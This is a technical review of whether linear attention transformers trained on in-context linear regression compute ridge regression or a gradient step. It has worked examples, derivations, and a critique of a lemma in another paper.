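# Linear transformers and ridge regression in context: the evidence and its limits for understanding trained attention models

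## What are in-context regression, ridge regression and linear attention?

In-context learning is the use of examples in a prompt to predict a new case without changing the model's weights. For example, a large language model given the lines "United States: Washington D.C." and "Argentina: Buenos Aires", followed by "India:", will usually continue with "New Delhi". These models are transformers, neural networks that turn a prompt into a sequence of vectors (tokens) and pass information between them using an operation called attention.

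In-context learning is hard to study in models trained on natural text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, pointed out that it was unclear how the tasks on which these models succeed relate to their training data. They instead trained transformers from scratch on synthetic problems, where the experimenter can specify the whole training distribution in a line or two. Linear regression became the main test case because, for a given amount of noise and number of examples, researchers can compute the best possible prediction and check how close the transformer comes.

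Theorists then simplified the transformer too, removing the softmax step from attention so they could work out algebraically what a trained network computes. People usually summarize the results by saying that these networks "do ridge regression" or "do gradient descent", though ridge regression and a step of gradient descent are different formulas that give different answers to the same prompt. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a recent review, describes transformers as learning to perform ridge or kernel regression within a single forward pass.

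### The standard experiment

One training example in the experiment of Garg and colleagues is a whole small regression problem. Draw a vector w* of d = 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. These are the task weights, and they never appear in the prompt. Draw inputs x₁, x₂, … from the same distribution and compute each label as yᵢ = w* · xᵢ. Then write out the prompt:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, xₙ₊₁

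The n labelled pairs are the context, and the unlabelled input at the end is the query. The transformer predicts yₙ₊₁, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true label. In practice the network predicts every label in the sequence from the pairs before it, so one prompt trains it on every context length up to n. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, and the next batch of prompts uses new task weights. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type network for 500,000 updates with 64 new prompts in each, or 32 million prompts in all.

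Learning happens at two levels. Pretraining changes the transformer's weights slowly, over millions of prompts. The weights are then frozen, and the network must compute anything specific to a particular w* in a single pass over one prompt.

The transformer's error on new tasks was 0.02 with 20 examples in the context and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. An exact solver would have no error with 20 or more examples, because 20 noiseless examples give 20 equations in 20 unknowns. The transformer comes close to this textbook method but doesn't quite equal it.

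Later papers keep this basic setup but change the details. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses 10 dimensions, 10 noiseless examples and inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples, and labels with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. Much of the theory also combines each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) into one token and gives the query a token with a zero in place of its label. This simplifies the analysis, which would have to track attention between one example's input and another example's label if inputs and labels were in separate tokens.

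### Three ways to predict the label

The context inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X, and their labels form a vector y. Each predictor below estimates the task weights as ŵ, then predicts the label of xₙ₊₁ as ŵ · xₙ₊₁.

Least squares chooses the ŵ that minimises ‖Xŵ − y‖², the total squared error on the context. When the examples leave only one such vector, it is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the context perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest. The Gram matrix XᵀX holds the sums of products of the input coordinates, so it varies with the inputs from prompt to prompt.

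Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the weights. It minimises ‖Xŵ − y‖² + λ‖ŵ‖² for some positive number λ, and the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which keeps it from chasing noise and steadies it when the inputs nearly line up with one another. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression turns into least squares, including the rule about the shortest vector.

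Gradient descent does not solve for ŵ at all. It starts from a guess and moves downhill on the loss. For the loss ½‖Xw − y‖² the gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which at w = 0 equals −Xᵀy, so a single step of size η from zero lands on

ŵ = ηXᵀy = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction is η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · xₙ₊₁). In words: measure how well the query lines up with each context input, and add up the labels in that proportion. With η = 1/n this is the "averaging" baseline against which Garg and colleagues compared their transformer. It is a weak method for their data. Its expected error there is (d + 1)/n, or about 0.53 at 40 examples, where the transformer's was 0.0006.

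All three predictors begin with the same vector, Xᵀy. Least squares multiplies it by the inverse of the Gram matrix, ridge regression by the inverse of the Gram matrix plus λ, and the gradient step by a fixed number. The difference is easiest to see in one dimension with two examples, a case that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses for least squares. There the Gram matrix is just x₁² + x₂². Take w* = 2 and no noise:

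| Context pairs (x, y) | Xᵀy | XᵀX | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 | One gradient step, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| (1, 2) and (1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.8 |

A step size of 0.2 happens to be exactly right for the first prompt but is far off on the second, where the inputs are smaller and the formula doesn't correct for their size. Ridge regression is wrong on both, because λ = 1 corrects for noise and these prompts have none, but it does adjust for the size of the inputs, which it computes from the prompt.

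### Why the training loss favours ridge regression

Suppose the entries of w* are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², and each label carries Gaussian noise of variance σ². Then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² is the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no other function of the prompt has a lower expected error.

Fix a prompt. If the network answers g, its expected squared error is (g − m)² plus the variance of the label, where m is the average value of the label given everything in the prompt. No answer can reduce the variance, so the best answer is g = m. The noise on the query's label averages to zero, so m is the dot product of xₙ₊₁ with the average of w* given the context (its posterior mean). It remains to find that average. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a candidate w given the context is proportional to

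exp(−‖Xw − y‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²)

The first factor measures how well w explains the labels and the second how plausible w was to begin with. Combine the exponents and this becomes

exp(−[‖Xw − y‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²] / 2σ²)

The bracket is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². It is quadratic in w, so the density is Gaussian and its mean is at its peak. The density peaks where the bracket is smallest, so its mean is the ridge solution.

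Under this formula, estimates shrink more towards zero when labels are noisier and less when tasks are more widely scattered. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, so the right λ is 0.25 when w* comes from the full Gaussian. Without noise, λ goes to zero, which is why least squares is the benchmark for Garg and colleagues' noiseless tasks.

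Pretraining does not use ridge solutions as targets, but minimising its loss still fits the model to the ridge predictions as closely as the architecture allows. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) show this in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* for a single layer of linear attention with standard Gaussian inputs and task weights. The layer predicts by taking the dot product of some weight vector with the query, and the pretraining loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between that vector and the ridge vector. The argument about g and m gives the same result for any model, in terms of predictions rather than weight vectors.

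Two cautions follow directly. A model that is too simple will stop at the nearest thing to ridge regression that it can express, which may be some other procedure altogether. And the pressure acts only on outputs: inverting a matrix and running many steps of gradient descent score equally well if they end at the same number. (The result also leans on the Gaussian prior. If the task weights come from a short fixed list, the optimal predictor is a different one.)

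### Softmax attention and linear attention

Attention is how one token takes in information from the others. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a key k, a value v and a query vector q. This "query vector" is a piece of the network's machinery and should not be confused with the query, the unlabelled input, though the query vector that matters here is the one belonging to that input's token. The dot product q · kᵢ is a score for how relevant token i is. The two kinds of attention differ only in what they do with the scores:

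Softmax attention: output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Linear attention: output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = q · kᵢ

In both cases the layer adds the output to the token's existing vector (the residual connection). Papers differ on whether to divide by a constant and whether the last token can attend to itself, but these details make little difference. Von Oswald and colleagues say that removing the softmax is their only change to the standard attention layer.

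Linear attention differs from softmax attention in its output range and its response to larger scores. Suppose three context tokens have scores 2, 0 and −2. Softmax gives them weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, while linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. The softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is an average of the values and stays within their range. The output of linear attention can fall outside it. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, doubling them all puts 98% of its weight on the first token, whereas linear attention just doubles its output. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Mokhtari, 2024) shows that in regression, as the scale of the scores grows, softmax attention concentrates on the context points closest to the query, and in the limit it copies the label of the nearest neighbour.

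Removing the softmax therefore removes normalisation, positivity and exponential weighting. Losing positivity can help on a linear task. A context input pointing directly away from the query is as informative as one pointing towards it, because the label of −x is minus the label of x. Linear attention can use that example by giving it a negative weight, whereas a softmax head has to give it a positive weight, however small.

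Linear attention is linear in the attention scores but not in its tokens. Its output multiplies a query, a key and a value, all of which come from the prompt, so a layer computes a cubic polynomial of its tokens and cannot perform division. A linear transformer is a stack of these layers with residual connections, usually without the MLPs, the small feed-forward networks that a full transformer applies to each token between attention layers.

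### Four claims that sound alike

"Transformers do ridge regression" can mean four different things: that some setting of the weights implements ridge regression, that the best setting does, that training reaches such a setting, or that a trained network's predictions agree with those of ridge regression. Every result about linear transformers and ridge regression concerns one of these claims, or occasionally two, and each claim needs different evidence.

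One can prove that a transformer can implement an algorithm by writing down weight matrices and multiplying them through. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) did this for full transformers in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. With a fixed number of layers, their construction either takes one gradient step on an example or adds one new example to an existing ridge solution using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse matrix without recomputing it. They note that this is enough to implement "(though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction in which masked linear attention, where each token sees only earlier ones, computes the exact least-squares solution of a simple regression task. Such constructions show that the architecture can perform the computation, but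 they are not evidence that any trained network works that way.

A claim about the best weights is a claim about which weights minimize the pretraining loss. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the best weights for a single linear attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent, with the gradient multiplied by a matrix that rescales directions. Results like this depend on the exact architecture and data distribution, because changing either one moves the minimum. For deep networks, the paper mostly proves the weaker claim that certain algorithms sit at critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero but the loss may or may not be the lowest available.

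Because the loss is not convex, knowing where a minimum is does not guarantee that training will reach it. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove that for one linear layer, gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small) reaches a global minimum from a suitable random start. In experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer and found that its weights matched their hand-built ones, up to rescalings that leave the output unchanged.

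The claim that a model's predictions match an algorithm's is the easiest to test, and the only one that can feasibly be tested on many large networks. Akyürek and colleagues gave the same contexts to a trained transformer and to textbook algorithms, then measured both the squared difference between their predictions and the distance between the weight vectors those predictions imply. On noiseless data, the squared difference between the transformer and least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. This is good evidence about the transformer's behaviour on similar prompts, but much weaker evidence about its mechanism, since quite different computations can agree this closely.

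Confusing the claims leads to errors. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) states as a lemma that optimally trained linear attention performs "exactly ridge regression", and its proof relies on the single-layer result of Ahn and colleagues. That result does describe optimal weights, but those weights implement one gradient step. Mahankali and colleagues, who analyse the same kind of layer, note that it cannot match ridge regression exactly because the ridge formula requires the inverse of a matrix that changes with every prompt.

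## Why does one layer of linear attention compute a gradient step?

One gradient step from zero predicts the query's label by adding up the context labels, each multiplied by the dot product of its input with the query. Linear attention adds up values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with a query vector. So the layer computes a gradient step if its weights put the inputs into the dot products and the labels into the values. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that do this.

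### Building the step by hand

Write each context pair as one token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the query as (xₙ₊₁, 0). Let the key and query matrices both copy the input part of a token and put a zero in place of the label. The score between context token i and the query token is then xᵢ · xₙ₊₁. Let the value matrix do the opposite, erasing the input and keeping the label, so that token i contributes (0, yᵢ). Scale the result by η/n and add it to the query token through the residual connection. The token's input stays as it was, and its empty label slot now holds

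(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · xₙ₊₁)

This is the prediction after one step of size η on the average loss (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖², starting from w = 0.

For example, take w* = (3, −1) and two context inputs, (1, 0) with label 3 and (1, 1) with label 2. The query is (2, 1), whose true label is 5. The scores are 2 and 3, so with η = 1 the layer outputs (3 × 2 + 2 × 3)/2 = 6. A gradient descent step gives ŵ = (2.5, 1), which predicts the same value, ŵ · (2, 1) = 6. The layer computes this prediction without forming ŵ.

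In the original construction, the value matrix outputs −yᵢ, so the final answer must be multiplied by −1. The minus sign is useful because the layer updates the context tokens as well as the query. It turns each context label into a residual, the label minus the prediction after the gradient step. In the example, the labels 3 and 2 become 0.5 and −1.5. A second layer could then take another step on those residuals, which is how the construction extends to deeper networks.

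The gradient step can also start from a nonzero guess w₀. If the value matrix contains w₀, it outputs w₀ · xᵢ − yᵢ, and the layer takes its step from w₀. But w₀ would be the same for every prompt, so zero is the natural choice when w* is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one.

This argument proves only that the layer can implement a gradient step. Many other weights give the same outputs, because the key and query matrices affect the outputs only through their product, and doubling that product while halving the value matrix leaves the outputs unchanged.

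### What a trained layer does

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on their standard task of 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions. The hand-built layer has one free number, η, which they set by searching for the value with the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks. They then compared the two layers on 10,000 validation tasks.

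The trained layer's loss fell to that of the gradient step and stayed there. Both predictions are linear in the query, so for each prompt, the derivative of each prediction with respect to the query is its weight vector. During training, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose to almost 1, and the distance between them fell close to zero.

Two layers can produce matching outputs with different weights, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Doubling one matrix and halving another can leave the layer's output unchanged, so they rescaled the trained matrices to remove this freedom, then averaged them with the hand-built ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and hand-built layers, and they found the same at several other problem sizes. Plots of the rescaled matrices also look like the construction. The key–query product is close to an identity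 matrix with a zero in the last diagonal entry, and the value product has a single large entry, for the label.

I find the test on larger inputs the most telling, 

because here both methods fail. The layers had trained on inputs between −1 and 1, and the test widened that range to as much as −2 to 2. An exact solver of noiseless problems would not care. A gradient step does, because doubling the inputs makes the loss four times as steep and the old step size overshoots. With η at its best value for the original range, the expected squared error goes from about half that of always answering zero to about five times that. The trained layer's loss climbed along the same curve as the gradient step's. The two also agreed when the task weights were larger, and when the inputs came from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions that the layer had never met in training.

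This is good experimental evidence that training produces the construction, at least for small problems with no noise and equal variance in every input direction.

### The best weights when input directions differ

A plain gradient step recovers the weights poorly when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as real inputs usually do. With many noiseless examples, Xᵀy/n is close to Cw*, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If one direction has variance 4 and another has variance 1, the step scales the first weight four times as much as the second, and no single step size corrects both. A preconditioner can correct both because it rescales each direction separately.

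Ahn and colleagues worked out the best one. Their Theorem 1 assumes Gaussian inputs with covariance C, standard Gaussian task weights and no label noise. Write λ₁, …, λ_d for the variances of the inputs along their principal axes (the eigenvalues of C, unrelated to the ridge penalty λ). The pretraining loss is then at its global minimum when the layer predicts with

ŵ = (1/n) A Xᵀy

where A is a fixed matrix that multiplies the i-th principal direction by

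aᵢ = 1 / ( ((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

This is a claim about the best weights.

Whatever its weights, a single linear layer depends on the context only through the sums of products XᵀX, Xᵀy and yᵀy. If the sign of w* flips, every label changes sign, and so does the correct answer. The part of the prediction that comes from Xᵀy also changes sign, but the parts that come from XᵀX and yᵀy do not. Since w* and −w* are equally likely, those parts move the prediction in the wrong direction as often as in the right one, so on average they only add error. In the best layer, those parts are therefore zero, and the prediction is a fixed matrix times Xᵀy, which is a preconditioned gradient step whatever the matrix is.

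It remains to choose the matrix. Let b = Xᵀy/n. Along the i-th principal direction, the best multiplier is the one that best predicts w*ᵢ from bᵢ, namely the average of w*ᵢbᵢ divided by the average of bᵢ². For Gaussian inputs these averages are

E[w*ᵢbᵢ] = λᵢ

E[bᵢ²] = λᵢ² + (λᵢ² + λᵢ Σₖ λₖ)/n

and dividing the first by the second gives aᵢ.

When C = diag(4, 1) and n = 10, the variances sum to 5, so the multipliers are 1/(4.4 + 0.5) = 0.20 and 1/(1.1 + 0.5) = 0.63. The plain inverse of the covariance would give 0.25 and 1. The table compares expected squared errors on this problem, where always predicting zero gives an error of 5.

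| Examples | Optimal multipliers | Error with optimal multipliers | Error with plain inverse | Error with best single step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 and 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.24 and 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The plain inverse does worse than no preconditioning with 10 examples but is nearly optimal with 100. With the single step size, the error never drops below 0.55, however long the context.

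### Why the trace term acts as regularisation

The sum of the variances, Σₖ λₖ, is the trace of the covariance matrix. It enters the formula because two input directions that are independent in the population will be slightly correlated in a finite sample of, say, 10 examples, so the weight on one direction contributes to the estimate for the other. This makes bᵢ a noisy measurement of w*ᵢ, and the best guess for w*ᵢ is therefore bᵢ shrunk toward zero.

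In the example, the layer recovers on average 82% of the weight on the high-variance direction (0.204 × 4) and 63% of the weight on the low-variance direction. The low-variance weight shrinks more because the same constant, 0.5, is added to a smaller number. With 100 examples, the constant falls to 0.05 and the shares rise to 98% and 94%. As n grows without limit, the shrinkage vanishes and A becomes the inverse covariance. Ahn and colleagues compare the trace term to a regulariser whose strength adapts to the sample size.

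Label noise adds to the same constant. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) allow noise of variance σ² and task weights of variance τ², and find that the trace Σₖ λₖ becomes Σₖ λₖ + σ²/τ². Multiplied by τ², this sum is the total variance of a label, signal and noise together. Shrinkage therefore occurs even with noiseless labels, because a single step cannot subtract the signal that the other directions explain, and that signal harms the estimate in the same way as noise.

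### Noisy labels, other inputs and nonlinear targets

Mahankali and colleagues derive the gradient step with a different proof, for noisy labels and standard Gaussian inputs. Their formula for the pretraining loss measures the layer's distance from the ridge vector. They prove that replacing this vector with ηXᵀy, for the right η, changes the loss only by a constant, so the gradient is the same for both targets at every setting of the layer's weights.

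The proof relies on rotational symmetry. Because no direction is special, the average of the outer product of Xᵀy with the ridge vector has to be a multiple of the identity matrix, and so does the average of the outer product of Xᵀy with itself. The ratio of the two multiples is η. For task weights of variance 1, it works out to

η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²)

on the summed loss. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions and noise of variance 0.25, that is 0.040, compared with 0.0625 for plain averaging.

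This result is also about the best weights. It is slightly stronger than Ahn and colleagues' theorem, which gives one minimiser, because Mahankali and colleagues show that all minimisers make the same predictions, even though their weights can differ.

Their second theorem covers inputs with unequal variances but makes a different assumption about the tasks, that their weights have covariance C⁻¹. A direction in which the inputs vary a lot therefore tends to have a small weight, and every direction contributes equally to the labels. The best preconditioner is then exactly C⁻¹ times a single number. In the case with 10 noiseless examples and input variances of 4 and 1, the multipliers become 0.19 and 0.77, compared with 0.20 and 0.63 for standard Gaussian task weights. The optimal preconditioner thus depends on how the tasks vary as well as on the inputs.

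Changing the labels matters much less. In a third theorem, the label is a nonlinear function of the input plus noise. The function is drawn from a family that has no preferred direction or sign, and neural networks of any depth with random Gaussian weights meet this condition. The best single layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, and only the step size can change. The layer cannot use the nonlinear structure, so the optimum is the same kind of linear predictor as before.

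### Does training reach the minimum?

Training can get stuck where the layer's key–query matrix and value weight are both zero. The layer's prediction depends on their product, so a small change to either one alone leaves the output at zero. The gradient is therefore zero at that point, although the loss is far from its minimum.

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow avoids this trap from a suitable start. They set the value weight for the label to a small number s, the key–query matrix to s times a random positive semidefinite matrix of norm 1, and every other entry to zero. Their condition requires s to be below a bound, which is about 0.54 in the example with variances 4 and 1. Gradient flow then converges to the minimum that Ahn and colleagues describe, with the same preconditioner.

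The proof mainly relies on a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the squared gradient norm from below by a multiple of the excess loss. The gradient therefore can't vanish while the loss is above its minimum, so the flow can't stall. The balanced initialization keeps the two factors away from zero long enough for the inequality to hold.

Under this theorem, training reaches the best weights if the steps are infinitely small, the loss is averaged over infinitely many prompts, and the initial weights already have zeros in the right places. Von Oswald and colleagues used ordinary minibatches and the Adam optimiser, so their experiment supports the result outside the theorem's conditions. Later theoretical work fills some of the gap. *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (2024) derives the flow's equations for general parameters and locates the optimum and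 saddle points in two cases. Wu and colleagues analyse pretraining on a finite number of tasks. They train the matrix A directly, which makes the loss convex, and show that with equal input variances the excess error after T tasks shrinks roughly as d²/T.

How the model is parameterized also affects the path training takes. Zhang and colleagues merge the key and query matrices into one, whereas a standard transformer keeps them separate. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in which the two versions followed markedly different learning trajectories. The training data also affect the path. In experiments in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), an early plateau in the loss ended sooner when training mixed several kinds of regression task than when it used only one.

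### Which changes the trained layer survives

After training, A is frozen, and everything about how the layer copes with new prompts follows from that.

Zhang and colleagues show that when a layer is pretrained on prompts with n examples and tested on a prompt with m, its error above that of the best linear predictor falls like 1/m + 1/n², ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and covariance. A longer test prompt reduces only the first term, because the shrinkage in A is still the amount that suited n examples. In the running example, with unlimited test examples, the error is 0.28 for a layer trained on 10-example prompts and 0.005 for one trained on 100-example prompts.

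The layer handles new tasks well. Because the preconditioner corrects for the inputs, the layer recovers any w* when the prompt is long enough, including one much larger than those in training. Noise in the labels averages out. If the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the layer approaches the best linear fit. The query can come from a different distribution than the context if the context is long, because the layer then has an accurate weight vector to apply to the query.

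A change in the covariance of the context inputs is another matter. If training used covariance C and the test prompt has covariance C′, then for long prompts the layer's weight vector is approximately

ŵ ≈ C⁻¹C′w*

which equals w* for every task only if C′ = C. Doubling all the inputs multiplies C by 4, so the layer's predictions are four times too large. Keeping the total variance the same doesn't help if its directions change: a layer trained on variances 4 and 1 and tested on 1 and 4 returns a quarter of the first weight and four times the second. Least squares gets all of these cases right, because it computes its correction from the prompt. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the test error of the optimal layer for a general change of this kind.

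Shifting the mean of the inputs causes a similar failure. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that linear attention is sensitive to this shift unless the inputs are centred first. A nonzero mean μ adds μμᵀ to the average of xxᵀ, which the frozen preconditioner doesn't cancel.

Varying the covariance during pretraining does not fix this, because one fixed matrix has to serve every prompt. Zhang and colleagues analysed this case theoretically, drawing the variance λᵢ of each coordinate afresh for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow still reaches a global minimum, but the layer predicts poorly there. With very long prompts, a multiplier a returns the fraction aλᵢ of each weight, and the average loss is smallest when a = E[λᵢ²]/E[λᵢ³] = 2/6 = 1/3. The layer is therefore right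 only when a coordinate's variance is 3, and its average prediction is a third of the correct one.

Full transformers are less constrained than the linear layer. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks on 20-dimensional problems and tested them on the same kind of random covariances. Networks trained with a single fixed covariance still worked on the random ones at their original scale, where the linear layer fails, but not when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on random covariances improved the results at the larger scales, though at nine times the variance the networks were still less accurate than least squares.

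## Is a single linear attention layer doing ridge regression?

A single linear attention layer does not do ridge regression. Ridge regression multiplies Xᵀy by the inverse of a matrix built from the prompt's own inputs, while the best linear attention layer uses the same preconditioner A, learned in pretraining, for every prompt. Two prompts from the same distribution have different Gram matrices (XᵀX), so the two methods give different predictions even on the prompts the layer trained on.

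### A one-dimensional example

Take inputs of variance 1, two examples in each prompt and no label noise. The theorem of Ahn and colleagues then gives the optimal layer a slope estimate of Σxy/(n + 2), or Σxy/4. Least squares, which is the limit of ridge regression when there is no noise, gives Σxy/Σx². If the true slope is 2:

| Context inputs | Σxy | Σx² | Least squares | Optimal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
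| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| √2 and √2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The layer always divides by 4, whereas least squares divides by the actual Σx², so the two agree only when Σx² equals 4.

No ridge penalty can account for the layer's output on every prompt. Ridge regression divides by Σx² + λ, so to match the layer, λ would have to be 2 on the first prompt and −4 on the last. A positive penalty can only pull the slope below the least-squares value of 2, so ridge regression can't produce the slope of 4 that the layer gives on the last prompt.

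The problem remains when the labels are noisy. If the noise and the slope both have variance 1, ridge regression divides by Σx² + 1, while the layer divides by 5 whatever the inputs are, according to the step-size formula of Mahankali and colleagues.

### Why no choice of weights would work

The example uses the weights that minimise the pretraining loss. Other weights can't produce ridge regression either, as one can show by counting degrees.

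A linear attention layer with one head outputs a cubic polynomial in the numbers in the prompt. Each additional head adds another cubic polynomial, so the output still has degree at most three.

Ridge regression contains a matrix inverse, which makes its prediction a ratio of polynomials. Consider prompts in which one context input has length t along the first axis and label 1, all the other context inputs and labels are zero, and the query is the unit vector along the first axis. Ridge regression predicts

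t / (t² + λ)

No polynomial p(t) can equal the ridge prediction t/(t² + λ) for every t. If one did, p(t)(t² + λ) would equal t, but that product is either zero or has degree at least two. The same argument rules out least squares, whose prediction on these prompts is 1/t.

The layer also cannot match ridge regression exactly throughout any open region of prompts. The layer's output is a polynomial in the prompt, while ridge regression's is a ratio of polynomials. If the two were equal throughout an open region, multiplying by the denominator would give a polynomial equation that holds for every prompt, but that equation fails for the prompts above. With Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, the two methods give exactly the same answer with probability zero.

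A deeper linear transformer still computes a polynomial in the prompt. The second layer takes cubic polynomials as inputs and returns a polynomial of degree at most 9, and L layers return one of degree at most 3^L. Ridge regression's prediction is not a polynomial in the prompt, so no linear transformer of finite depth equals it on all prompts.

What extra layers do provide is powers of the Gram matrix. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, show that multilayer linear attention can build estimators of the form

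a₀Xᵀy + a₁(XᵀX)Xᵀy + a₂(XᵀX)²Xᵀy + …

with a highest power that can grow exponentially with depth. A degree of 3^L leaves room for powers up to (3^L − 3)/2, which is 0 for one layer, 3 for two and 12 for three. Particular models can stay well under this ceiling. In the linear-attention model of *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), for example, the output of L layers has degree at most L in the covariance of the context inputs.

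Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows a trained layer not using the Gram matrix XᵀX. The task is to sort points into two classes when some of the context labels are missing. They enter each missing label as a zero, so an unlabelled point changes XᵀX but adds nothing to Xᵀy. They kept about 10 labelled points in the context and increased the number of unlabelled ones to around 10,000. The single layer's accuracy did not change, although the extra points carry information about where the classes lie. Models with two or more layers did use them.

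### How large is the error on average?

The layer cannot match ridge regression exactly, but it might still come close on a typical prompt, because polynomials can approximate ratios. A short calculation gives the size of the gap when the inputs and task weights are standard Gaussian and there is no noise.

Since y = Xw*, a gradient step of size η produces the estimate ηXᵀXw*, which misses w* by (I − ηXᵀX)w*. The expected squared length of this vector is the layer's expected squared error on the query. It needs two averages:

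E[XᵀX] = nI

E[(XᵀX)²] = n(n + d + 1)I

For the second, we write XᵀX as the sum of the n matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ and multiply the sum by itself. The n(n − 1) products of two different examples each average to I. The n products of an example with itself have the form ‖x‖²xxᵀ. Their off-diagonal entries average to zero, and each diagonal entry averages to 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2, because the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3. Each diagonal entry of the full sum therefore averages to n(n − 1) + n(d + 2) = n(n + d + 1).

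The expected error is therefore

d − 2ηnd + η²n(n + d + 1)d

It is smallest at η = 1/(n + d + 1), the step size in the theorem of Ahn and colleagues when all input directions have variance 1. Substituting this value leaves

d(d + 1) / (n + d + 1)

A model that always predicts zero has an error of d, so the layer fails to recover a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the signal variance. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, this fraction is 21/61, or 34%. Least squares has no error, and the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues failed to recover 0.06%.

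With 20 examples, the layer misses 51% of the signal, while least squares again misses none. To reduce its error to 1%, the layer would need 99(d + 1) examples, or 2,079 in 20 dimensions.

### When does the gap close?

The gap shrinks when contexts are much longer than the input dimension. XᵀX/n is then close to the population covariance in every prompt, so one fixed matrix can approximate the inverse for each prompt. This requires test inputs to have the same covariance as the pretraining inputs.

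Label noise also narrows the gap. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) gives the layer's exact error at any noise level and a formula for ridge regression's error that holds when n and d are both large. Its simulations in 200 dimensions closely match the formulas. The table shows the share of signal variance that each method misses, computed from these formulas at two ratios of signal variance to label-noise variance.

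| Examples per dimension | Ridge, ratio 4 | Layer, ratio 4 | Ridge, ratio 0.25 | Layer, ratio 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% | 38.5% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 11.1% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 4.8% |

When noise dominates and the context is short, the two methods are almost the same because the penalty λ is large compared with the Gram matrix XᵀX. The inverse (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ is then close to I/λ, so ridge regression reduces to a small gradient step.

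When the signal dominates, the errors of the layer and ridge regression both go to zero as the context grows, but their ratio tends to one plus the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 5 in the left half of the table. Ridge regression has only the noise left to average out, while the layer also has to average out the signal from the other input directions, because a single step can't subtract it. So the layer is "nearly optimal" only if a constant factor doesn't matter. Wu and colleagues compare the layer with tuned ridge regression using rates that ignore constant factors, and find that the rates agree in some settings.

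### The lemma in *Bigger Is Safer*

*Bigger Is Safer* bases its theory of robustness on the equivalence that the degree argument rules out. According to its Lemma 3.1, a single multi-head linear attention layer pretrained to a global optimum on noisy linear regression gives the ridge prediction on any context, with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

The proof cites Ahn and colleagues for the claim that the layer carries out one gradient step on a regularised least-squares objective. It then observes that ridge regression minimises this objective, and concludes that the attention weights compute the ridge solution. This doesn't follow, because a single gradient step doesn't generally reach the minimum. The cited theorem also doesn't involve a penalty. It concerns plain squared error and noiseless labels, for which the lemma's λ would be zero. Adding a penalty wouldn't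 change the first step from w = 0, because the gradient of λ‖w‖² is zero there.

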